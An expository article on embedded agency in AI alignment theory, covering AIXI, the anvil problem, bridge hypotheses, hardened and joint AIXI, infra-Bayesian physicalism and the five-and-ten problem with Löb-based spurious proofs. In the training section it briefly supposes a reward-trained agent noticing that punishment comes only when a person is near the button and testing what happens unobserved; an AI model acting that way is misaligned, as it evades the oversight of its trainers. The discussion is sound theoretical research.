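# Embedded agency problems that dualistic agent models could not show

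## Agents modeled from outside their world

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they learn about and act on, such as people, robots, and programs running on servers. It is part of the theory of rational agents and took its present shape in research on AI alignment, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It began as a reaction to an older model that puts the agent outside the world and connects the two by fixed channels, one for actions and one for perceptions. Much of the theory of ideal learning and decision-making still uses this model. Its purest form is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, and the problems of embedded agency are hard to see without first understanding how AIXI works.

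### Agent and environment

AIXI comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, with a human supervisor supplying the reward. The history is the full record of past actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. An environment gives the probability of each percept after every possible history and action. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can without knowing which environment it faces.

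A Bayesian agent handles that ignorance with a prior, a set of starting probabilities over the candidate environments, which it revises as percepts come in. Suppose a machine has a button that always pays 62 cents and a lever that pays either a dollar or nothing. The lever pays nine times in ten in one candidate environment, the generous one, and three times in ten in the other, the stingy one. The agent starts at even odds, pulls the lever once and gets the dollar. Before the pull, the chance of being in the generous environment and winning was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of being in the stingy one and winning was 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. By Bayes' rule, the agent now gives the generous environment a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent, which raises the expected reward of another pull from 60 cents to 75.

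With one round to play, the agent should press the button, which pays 62 cents, because pulling pays only 60 on average. With two rounds, it should pull first. The first pull brings an average of 60 cents. After a win, which happens 60 percent of the time, the agent pulls again for an expected 75 cents, and after a loss it presses the button for 62. The expected total is about 130 cents, compared with 124 for pressing the button twice. An agent that looked only one round ahead would press the button every time and never find out which environment it was in.

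### The AIXI equation

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, so it needs a prior over all of them. It uses one that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace the idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam, who advised preferring the simplest. The Solomonoff prior does both by keeping every program and giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2 to the power −ℓ. That weight is the probability of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit, which is about one in a thousand for a particular 10-bit program and one in a million for a particular 20-bit program.

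Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The letter *q* stands for a program that represents one candidate environment. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Given *q* and the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, it outputs observations *o* and rewards *r*. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs whose output matches a given sequence of percepts. The agent has already received the early part of that sequence, so a program that gets any of it wrong is permanently excluded. The agent learns only through this elimination. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since a noisy environment is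 a mixture of deterministic ones. The formula omits the division in Bayes' rule because it would scale every option equally and leave the choice unchanged.

The square bracket contains the rewards from the present step *k* to the end of the agent's life at step *m*. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action after that percept arrives. They are in order of time, as in the two-round lever calculation, where the agent's second choice depended on its first result. The outermost "arg max" returns the best action rather than its value. The agent takes that action, receives a percept, and repeats the whole calculation.

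That line contains four assumptions, all of them easy to read past.

In *U*(*q*, *a*₁..*a*ₘ), the actions are inputs to the program *q*, and nothing in the program determines them. The result of a different action is therefore always defined, because the same program can be run with that action instead.

AIXI also requires more computation than anything it models. A computer can run every *q*, but not AIXI, which weighs all of them at once. Leike points out that an AIXI's environment therefore cannot contain other AIXIs.

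Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. They share the tapes that carry actions and percepts, but each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The programs that serve as the agent's hypotheses therefore don't include the agent's own workings. A program may simulate a world that contains a robot body, but it reads the body's movements from the action tape instead of simulating a processor in the robot's head that produces them.

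Finally, the agent receives a numerical reward as part of its percept. Hutter gives a practical reason for this design, which is that people will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what counts as good. The agent therefore never has to work out which things in the world its goal is about.

### What AIXI achieves, and when

AIXI has a reputation as the optimal agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the precise sense in which this is true: no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the Solomonoff weights. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this average, so the theorem is close to a restatement of the definition.

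It also does not follow that AIXI does well in every environment, and no agent could. Hutter shows this with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and action 1 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two are swapped, so whichever action an agent takes first leads to hell in one of the environments.

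Hutter therefore proved a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are considered, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. For any policy and any rival that departs from it, some environment rewards the policy at the point of departure and punishes the rival.

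More damagingly, the same paper shows that an unlucky choice of programming language, or formally of *U*, can ruin the agent, because program length depends on that choice. For any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that puts almost all its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI with this "dogmatic" prior follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above some tiny threshold. Because AIXI never deviates, it never sees any evidence against the predicted loss of reward.

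The results that still hold are mostly about prediction. AIXI learns to predict correctly the rewards of the course of action it follows, but in general not the rewards of actions it doesn't take. Stronger results about action require either a more restricted class of environments or a different agent. For example, a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent approaches the best possible reward if it can recover from any mistake and the environment's next response depends only on its current state and the agent's action. Leike proved something similar for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The agent's expected performance approaches the optimum in every environment in the class.

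All of these results about learning to predict or act well in an unknown environment require the agent's prior to give the true environment positive probability. This condition is called realizability, or a grain of truth in game theory. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, distinguish what holds without it from what does not. Prediction keeps a relative guarantee. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, a Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its prior by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. For a program of ℓ bits under the Solomonoff prior, this bound is ℓ bits over all time. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions provide no such guarantee without realizability.

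Leike considers realizability a weak assumption when the class contains all computable environments, and notes that current physics gives no sign of being uncomputable. That seems fair for an agent outside the world that interacts with it through a channel, but it is much less clear for an agent inside the world, because a world containing AIXI is not computable.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research organization, explain the difference with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and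 nothing in it can change how he thinks.

Emmy, shown as a robot in the accompanying drawings, acts in the real world. She is part of her environment, so her choice of action is a fact about that environment rather than an input to a separate function. She is smaller than the world and cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so both she and the world can damage or alter the machinery she thinks with.

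Agents like Alexei and AIXI are *dualistic*: the theory models them as separate from their environment, which they touch only through fixed input and output channels. Other writers say "Cartesian", after Descartes' division of mind from matter, and Hutter accepts the label. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI "a Cartesian dualist" whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. An *embedded* agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant give four properties of such agents:

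- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

These problems overlap a good deal. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. Because the copies act as the agent does, it is then no longer obvious where the agent's output channel is.

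Leike calls the dualistic model accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which explains much of the model's popularity. Hutter's 2003 paper discusses a robot that must learn to recharge its battery before the battery runs flat. The paper treats this as a shortage of time to learn and offers built-in reflexes as the remedy. It represents the robot's death as a reward of zero at every later step, which is a reasonable way to make the agent avoid dying. But the equation has no term for the fact that the battery also powers the computation the agent uses to avoid dying.

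Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality in terms of an agent far bigger than its world, and that an agent like Emmy faces problems different in kind from the ones AIXI solves approximately well. They do not object that AIXI can't be run. Hutter never meant it to run as written, and describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Cut-down approximations have learned tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man from scratch, but the purpose of AIXI was to define ideal behavior. Demski and Garrabrant accept this kind of theory. They compare the complaint that AIXI can't be run to a programmer's objection that an abstract model is too slow to use, when the model was meant to explain something that also holds for faster programs. They do not need their own answers to run either, and some embedded models keep the idealization of unlimited computation.

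Four problems became prominent as researchers tried to model the agent as part of its environment: how it learns about a world that contains it, how it evaluates actions it will not take, how it reasons about reasoners that include itself, and what its goals mean once its picture of the world changes. None of them is visible in the AIXI equation. The separation of agent and environment may have hidden them. If so, other modeling assumptions that look just as harmless may be hiding problems that nobody has yet stated.

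## Learning about a world that contains the learner

A person who studies the brain also learns about her own. She can work out, without being hit, that a blow to the head might change how she thinks. Naturalized induction is the problem of designing a learner that can reason about itself this way. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger asks for an algorithm that makes accurate predictions from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as part of the physical world that the hypotheses describe.

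The problem cannot arise for AIXI, because the last sum in its equation fixes in advance two things that an embedded learner would have to find out. Actions are inputs to the programs, so no hypothesis has to explain where they come from. Percepts are whatever a program prints, so no hypothesis has to specify which part of the world is the observer. AIXI can therefore consider any computable hypothesis about what the world is like, but none about how it is connected to that world.

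### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "anvil problem" for the worry that such an agent might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) discusses the case in a dialogue between himself and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI.

A robot that runs AIXI, or a very good approximation of it, could open its own case and point its camera at the circuits inside. It could learn a great deal this way, because programs that describe a box of chips, wires and fans would predict the images better than programs that don't, and would correctly predict what the camera shows when a cable comes loose. Xia proposes adding a scanner that reads each transistor and sends its state to the agent as a 0 or a 1. The agent would then also learn to predict data about the hardware that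 computes its decisions.

Now the robot holds an anvil over the open case, and the agent evaluates letting go. It runs each surviving program with "let go" as the next action, and a good program returns a picture of the anvil landing on the circuits. The equation then takes the maximum over the agent's possible actions at every step after the impact, up to *m*. Those maxima are outside the programs, so nothing that happens inside a program can remove them or make the agent worse at finding them. The agent therefore plans what it will do after the anvil lands as if its memory and judgment will be intact. It has an accurate model of the wrecked circuits, but no hypothesis in which its later choices depend on them.

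An agent's expectations about what it will perceive once its camera is out of the way depend on its past. Bensinger suggests that an agent that has always lived in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. One that has learned that grit on the lens blurs its picture might expect a clearer view.

An obvious repair is to add hypotheses in which the percepts end. Xia proposes a special "death" symbol that only further death symbols can follow, or programs that halt. Bensinger objects that a program that reproduces the history so far and then halts on impact needs an extra rule that nothing in the history supports. A shorter program without the rule fits the same history, so the Solomonoff prior favors it. Xia answers that the prior can predict endings in general. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for example, one of its leading predictions would be 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger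 replies that a robot's history is instead an irregular series of ups and downs, in which every bad stretch has so far given way to something else.

This part of the case against AIXI seems overstated. Its prior already includes endings, because some programs run forever without printing anything more. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts therefore add up to less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter attribute the gap to the possibility that the interaction terminates. If the gap counts as death, with zero reward from then on, AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on the course it follows tends to zero, whatever the true danger, because it only ever gathers evidence of survival. It may still believe that some action it never takes would probably kill it. Under this treatment, an agent that already knows its environment will avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1 and seek it if they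 run from −1 to 0, although adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't affect behavior.

People also disagree about which program is shorter. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued that once a program contains accurate physics, it needs an extra rule to keep printing lively scenes after the anvil has crushed the camera. Another commenter pointed out that every candidate program already has to single out the camera's location, because it must print what arrives there. Nobody has worked out what the shortest such program prints once the camera is destroyed.

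An anvil that scrambles part of AIXI's memory but leaves its camera working is a better test than one that destroys AIXI. The percepts continue, so a hypothesis that they will end doesn't help. AIXI still expects to remember everything and to choose as well as before.

### What rewards and training can teach

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on drafts of Bensinger's argument, and one of them rejected most of it. The specialist wrote that no learner, human or AIXI, knows that an action is fatal before it has evidence, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. The specialist also saw no real distinction between an end to observations and an unending "black" observation with the worst possible reward, which AIXI can represent. Nor did the specialist think a chip fault would harm the theory, because an environment in which the command to stretch the left arm starts to move the right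 one is still computable.

On this view, the people who control the rewards can in practice raise AIXI as parents raise a child, giving it bad rewards whenever it strays toward danger. This might be easier than parenting, because AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because the agent will watch its own hand move through a camera and use what it sees to model its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces the action signals.

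Bensinger replies that such training teaches the agent to predict what its trainers consider deadly. If a threat is so exotic that the trainers would miss it, the agent will correctly predict no punishment and ignore the threat. Small punishments near a cliff also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and a good Bayesian might find that possibility worth testing. An intelligent agent will also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, which gives it a reason to find out what happens when nobody is there.

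These are real difficulties, but most of them trouble any agent that learns from rewards. In his better argument, Bensinger separates two sources of error. An agent can go wrong because it has seen too little, which is forgivable, or because its prior is biased against the truth, which more data may never correct. AIXI was meant to make only the first kind of error, but it also makes the second, as its response to others' accidents shows. A person who sees a brain injury change someone's behavior assumes that her own brain is the same sort of thing and concludes that an injury could change her too. An AIXI agent that watches an anvil destroy its twin gains only one more observation, because its own percepts continue as before and it has no hypothesis of the form "I am one of those". Bensinger accepts that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually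 learned one.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a way for AIXI to come close, using a gap in the agent's definition. The AIXI equation determines what the agent does after any history that its own choices could have produced. A malfunctioning machine produces other histories, which include an action the agent would not have chosen, and someone has to decide how the agent should treat them.

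Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the circuits, and the robot turns right when its calculation called for left. The simplest rule is to record "right" as the action. The next percept, a view of the right-hand wall, fits that record and needs no explanation. Similarly, if a friend borrows the controller for one turn of a video game, the friend's bad move is no evidence about the rules of the game. An agent with this rule never learns that magnets are a problem. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor. With this rule, the robot keeps going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

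Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, which Wyeth calls "hardened" AIXI, disregards the recorded actions and recalculates at every step what it would have chosen, given the percepts so far. The history now contains "left" followed by a view of the right-hand wall, and the surviving programs have to account for the mismatch. The short explanation is a physical one, that a magnet in that position turns left commands into right turns. After enough harmless tampering, the laws the agent has learned imply that a crushed circuit would garble its commands permanently, so it has a reason to avoid anvils without having been hit by one. Its expected reward under interference provably equals that of ordinary AIXI in an environment whose rules include the interference.

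The specialist's reply that a chip fault is "just another environment" is true only for an agent whose record keeps the intended action and lets the percepts show what happened instead. The specialist assumed such a record without saying so, but under the other rule the same fault is invisible.

Hardened AIXI still doesn't learn that it is a computer. It takes its choices as given and treats its circuits as an unreliable channel that carries them, which may be enough to keep it away from anvils. Upgrades are harder because more computing power would improve the choices themselves, and nobody has shown that an approximation of hardened AIXI would see a reason to acquire it.

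### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposes letting the agent learn how it is connected to the world. Each hypothesis would then combine a description of a physical universe, which doesn't mention what anyone perceives, with a *bridge hypothesis*, which links physical states to the agent's experience, such as "when this register holds that pattern of charges, I perceive a 3." AIXI instead has a fixed rule that a perceived 3 is a 3 on the program's output tape, and no evidence can revise that rule.

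The change also alters what counts as simple. AIXI looks for the shortest program that would print its percepts. Bensinger wants the agent to look for the simplest lawful universe that would produce data like its own, together with a simple bridge. The bridge ties experience to a particular component, and under the hypothesis's physics the anvil will crush that component. The hypothesis therefore describes a world that continues without the agent, with no special treatment of the anvil. The agent can also apply the same bridge to other machines of its kind and learn from what happens to them.

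Bensinger concedes that this is informal and that no one has yet shown mathematically that it works better than AIXI. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* adds that drawing a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridges is risky, since the prior might penalize complexity too heavily on one side. It also warns that a format for bridges that suits one kind of brain might fail once the brain expands onto new hardware and has new kinds of experiences.

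In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld (2017) doubts that a solution exists. A bridge has to connect an agent's observation, which is something like a number or a string of text, to a model of the physical world, which contains atoms. A world containing only rocks has no agents, but beyond such easy cases, nothing in the physics labels a lump of matter as "the agent that observes 3". Oesterheld suspects that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a physical process carries out a given algorithm. Comparing outputs does not settle the question, because different algorithms can have the same outputs. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, both put any list in order, but by different steps.

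This matters for choice as well as for prediction. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. Both start from probabilities over possible worlds, and an embedded agent gets those probabilities partly by working out which worlds contain it. Oesterheld imagines five equally likely worlds. Two have no agents, and a third has no agent that makes the current observation, so the agent rules out all three. In each of the remaining two, exactly one agent makes the observation, and the two agents act differently. An evidential agent can now pick the action that goes with the better world, but only because it has decided who counts as the agent in each world.

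Oesterheld then describes cases where that decision is debatable. Two similar agents sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The world gains 1 unit of value if the first agent presses and loses 50 if the second does. You know that the first agent is you. If the second is similar enough to count as you too, you might be either one, and at even odds a press is worth (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5, so causal decision theory recommends not pressing. If the second is someone else, causal decision theory recommends pressing for the sure gain of 1. Evidential decision theory recommends not pressing in both cases, as long as the agents' choices are strongly correlated, because pressing would be evidence that the other agent presses too.

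To make the problem apply to evidential decision theory too, Oesterheld puts the two agents in two possible worlds, only one of which is real. If the agent in the second world is not you, your existence proves that the second world is not real, so pressing the button is safe. If that agent might be you, you should not press it under either theory. Whether to press therefore depends on whether a near-copy is you, a question that may have no answer.

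Oesterheld avoids the question by having the agent pretend to be a non-physical extra entity that exists in every possible world, and choose according to how the real things in each world correlate with it. This removes the need for a bridge, but the agent can no longer learn from the fact that it exists. It refuses to press the button in the two-world case even when the second world obviously contains nothing like it. The approach is also useless to a causal decision theorist, because a non-physical entity causes nothing.

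This doubt matters less for the anvil example than for the button example. An agent can learn that its decisions come from the box under the anvil without a general theory of which processes implement which algorithms. It may need such a theory if it is a program that runs in many places at once, or if it has to deal with imperfect copies of itself.

### One prior for actions and percepts

A more direct remedy, without bridges, is to stop treating actions as inputs. The history becomes a single string, *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂ and so on, where *a* is an action and *e* is a percept, and the Solomonoff prior covers the whole string. Each hypothesis then has to account for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth recalls believing, years earlier, that this change had solved the problem, though other researchers generally assumed it would fail. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI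 can't work as an embedded agent, found none, and set out with Hutter to supply one.

The resulting agent, *joint AIXI*, evaluates an action by computing which percepts the joint prior predicts, given the history and that action. It differs from AIXI in how it updates the weights of hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses start at even odds. Under the first, the agent pulls a lever with probability 0.9 and the lever gives a reward. Under the second, the agent pulls it with probability 0.1 and the lever gives no reward. When joint AIXI considers pulling the lever, it gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent, because that hypothesis assigned pulling a higher probability. AIXI would keep the odds even until it saw whether the lever gave a reward. Joint AIXI thus treats its own actions as evidence about the world, much as evidential decision theory does.

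Joint AIXI loses realizability. AIXI's prior needs to contain only the environment, but the joint prior would also have to contain the process that chooses the actions. That process is joint AIXI itself, which is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the prior, so the prior cannot contain it. Wyeth and Hutter have nothing useful to assume about the actions, so they let an adversary choose them.

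The test case is about as simple as an environment can be. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and its next percept is a reward equal to that output. AIXI's prior includes a short program for copying, which is never wrong, so the probability that AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct percepts can never fall below a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions along which that probability goes to zero. This can happen without joint AIXI becoming certain of the wrong percept, because its probability for the correct one falls short of 1 by some minimum margin infinitely often, and the probabilities multiply. If it assigns 0.99 to the correct percept on a hundred such occasions, the probability it assigns to all of them together is about 37 percent, and after a thousand it is about 1 in 23,000.

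A second theorem gives a better result for a normalized prior, in which the probability of each possible next symbol is divided by the sum of those probabilities at each step, so that they add up to 1. With this prior, the agent comes to predict every deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions the adversary picks, provided the interaction never ends. It is not known whether anything similar holds when the environment involves chance, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

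In the copying environment, the normalized agent becomes nearly certain of the correct percept, so the original agent must give the wrong percept almost no probability relative to the right one. Taken together with the other theorem results, this means the original agent's missing probability can only reflect doubt about whether there will be another percept at all. Normalization removes that doubt by assuming in advance that the history continues, which rules out exactly the kind of ending that an agent under an anvil ought to consider.

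None of this shows that joint AIXI would fail if someone could run it. The agent picks its own actions and may never produce the adversary's sequence, which has to be uncomputable. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 forever. The history is then an endless string of 1s, which the Solomonoff prior easily learns to predict. To fail there, joint AIXI would have to keep acting in a pattern that no program could generate. This remains possible because its policy is not known to be computable, but no one has shown that it happens.

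Wyeth and Hutter also mention a hybrid that may be the more natural definition. It takes from each joint hypothesis only its predictions of percepts given actions, and it updates the weights on the percepts alone. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's prior does, so the adversary's trick does not work against it.

Even a successful joint AIXI would solve only part of the original problem. It can learn regularities in its own behavior, but the string still has designated places for actions and percepts, so the bridge remains fixed. Wyeth restores realizability with reflective oracles, which let an agent's hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself.

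### Agents inside the computation

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, embeds the agent in the universe's computation by degrees. In the most extreme version, the agent is a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and no bits are set aside for actions or percepts. The machine updates the agent's bits by the same rules as all the others, so the world can improve, damage or erase the agent at any step. Because the agent cannot be defined by the choices it makes, Orseau and Ring ask which string of bits, up to a given length, would be best to put on the tape at the start. The answer depends on the beliefs about the universe held by the people who build the agent, and on their own measure of how well things turn out.

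The anvil is not a puzzle on this account, because a string that destroys itself to no purpose scores badly and so isn't the best string. But the account gives no rule for how the agent learns. This leaves the difficult work to the builders, who need their own prior over universes that contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the extreme model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

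In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a formal theory of naturalized induction. It keeps the agent's point of view but changes what the agent's hypotheses are about. Each hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of computations, including those whose results the agent doesn't yet know. A construction called the bridge transform derives from such a hypothesis which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, a computation is running if a different output would have required different physical facts. The agent finds itself by looking for where its own source code is running. This directly answers Oesterheld's doubt because the agent derives its bridge from a general rule instead of guessing it, although one can still dispute whether the rule picks out the right things.

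The "infra-Bayesian" part addresses the problem that the agent is smaller than its world. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges a policy by its worst case across the set. The agent can therefore know some regularities of the world and leave the rest unspecified, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would need a complete hypothesis that happens to be true.

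Besides giving up the single prior, the theory restricts what an agent can value. The agent's goals concern which computations are running and what they output, and the mathematics requires that an additional running computation never make things worse. The agent therefore can't prefer that an experience not occur, so it can't rank a life of pure suffering below no life. Many people would reject that as an account of their own values.

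Wyeth finds the infra-Bayesian program more promising on closer study, and describes it as an attempt to invent algorithms with provably good properties. But Wyeth questions how much anyone could learn from such a proof about a superintelligent system they had not designed, since that system could have improved its algorithms beyond the point where the theorists stopped.

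## The five-and-ten problem and reasoning about actions not taken

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. AIXI handles this choice easily because its hypotheses take actions as inputs. It runs each hypothesis once with "take the $5" and once with "take the $10", then compares the rewards.

An embedded agent's choice is an event in the world it is reasoning about. If the agent understands itself well enough, it can work out whether it will take the $5 or the $10. It must then judge what would happen if it took the other bill, although its own model rules that out. An *action counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an everyday example of how one can go wrong: I only want money, so if I take the $5, then $5 must be more than $10, and therefore I should take the $5. No person would make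 this mistake, but several formal definitions of a good decision fail in much the same way.

The simplest failure involves conditional probability. An agent might evaluate an action A by asking how probable each outcome B is, given that it takes A:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\ \&\ A)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, then P(A) is zero. The probability of A together with any outcome is also zero, so the conditional probability of each outcome given A is 0/0. The value of taking the $10 is therefore undefined rather than low, and the agent cannot compare it with the value of taking the $5.

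An ideal Bayesian agent is especially vulnerable to this problem. It assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given program outputs, so if it knows its own source code, it knows its own action. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a more limited reasoner can have the problem too, because it may still find out what it is about to do.

### A proof for taking the $5

An agent that reasons by formal proof can fail differently, by reaching a definite answer that is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant show this with two short programs, an agent A and a universe U:

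```
A:  search for proofs of sentences of the form
      "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and
       if A outputs 10 then U outputs y"
      where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof with x > y turns up, output 5
    otherwise, output 10

U:  if A outputs 10, output 10
    if A outputs 5, output 5
```

The agent and the universe are programs that can each refer to the other's code by a standard technique called quining. The universe gives the agent whichever amount it picks. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems obvious that no such proof exists.

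The reason is Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can describe their own proofs. One such system is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One might expect it to prove, for every statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. In fact it can prove this only about statements that it can prove anyway. If the system proves that a proof of P would make P true, then it proves P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

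$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

Now let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0." The argument is easiest to follow for an agent whose search covers every possible proof:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent finds that proof, or another one with x > y. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The universe then outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
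4. The second half begins "if A outputs 10", and the agent does not output 10. In formal logic, an "if" sentence whose first part is false counts as true, whatever comes after it. The second half is therefore true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing except the code of the two programs, which means that the formal system can carry them out itself. It proves □P → P.
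6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 4 departs from the ordinary meaning of "if the agent took the $10". The sentence "if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0" is true only because the agent doesn't output 10, and it would be equally true with any other outcome in place of 0. The system can also prove the sensible sentence, "if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 10", which follows directly from the universe's code. The two sentences don't contradict each other, and together they imply that the agent does not output 10, which is correct.

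Every sentence the agent has proved is therefore true, so a longer search will never turn up a refutation. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. They also describe a wider pattern that can occur without proofs, the *spurious counterfactual*, in which an agent wrongly judges an action to be bad, doesn't take it, and so never gets the experience that might have corrected the judgment.

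A real search has to stop somewhere, and an agent that stops early enough will take the $10. With a limit on the search, step 2 no longer follows from the existence of a proof, because the proof might be too long for the agent to find. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that covers this case. Roughly, it replaces "provable" with "provable within a given length", and the conclusion holds once the limit is large enough. The spurious proof has to include the limit, but writing a number *n* takes only about log *n* digits, so the proof grows far more slowly than the limit. An agent with a large enough limit therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

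The five-and-ten problem interests Demski and Garrabrant because everything in it is known and the agent only has to pick the larger amount of money, yet a natural way of formalizing the choice still fails. They are not worried that a future machine will literally take the wrong bill. People somehow manage to choose correctly. A woman who knows that she will take the $10 may find it odd to imagine taking the $5, and may even conclude that she would have to be blind to do it. Her absurd prediction does no harm because it concerns the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd prediction concerns the better one.

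### Repairs to the proof search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent looks only for proofs that favor taking the $5. A less biased agent would accept any proof about what both actions lead to and then take the better one. Its choice would then depend on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs before long ones, it takes the $10, because the non-spurious proof needs to cite only two lines of the universe's code.

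This works only when the universe is easy to predict. If the universe is replaced with a long and convoluted program that gives the same outputs, the honest proof has to work through all of that code. The spurious proof can skip most of it, and doesn't get much longer as the universe becomes harder to predict. In a sufficiently complicated universe, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Garrabrant had conjectured informally that proof length might still be a guide to what really follows from a false assumption. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where it isn't. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, and 0 otherwise. Action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Peano arithmetic is consistent,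 as nearly all mathematicians believe, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10.

Peano arithmetic nevertheless proves that action 1 leads to 0. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. By the universe's payoff rule, Peano arithmetic must then be consistent. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 leads to 10. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the search succeeded, and therefore that the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is 10. This amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a system can do this only if it is inconsistent. This contradicts the supposition, so action 1 leads to 0. The agent's search fails, and the agent takes action 2 for a payoff of 5.

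One step in that proof goes from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. The step is logically valid, but someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 is asking about the action's effects, with the past held fixed.

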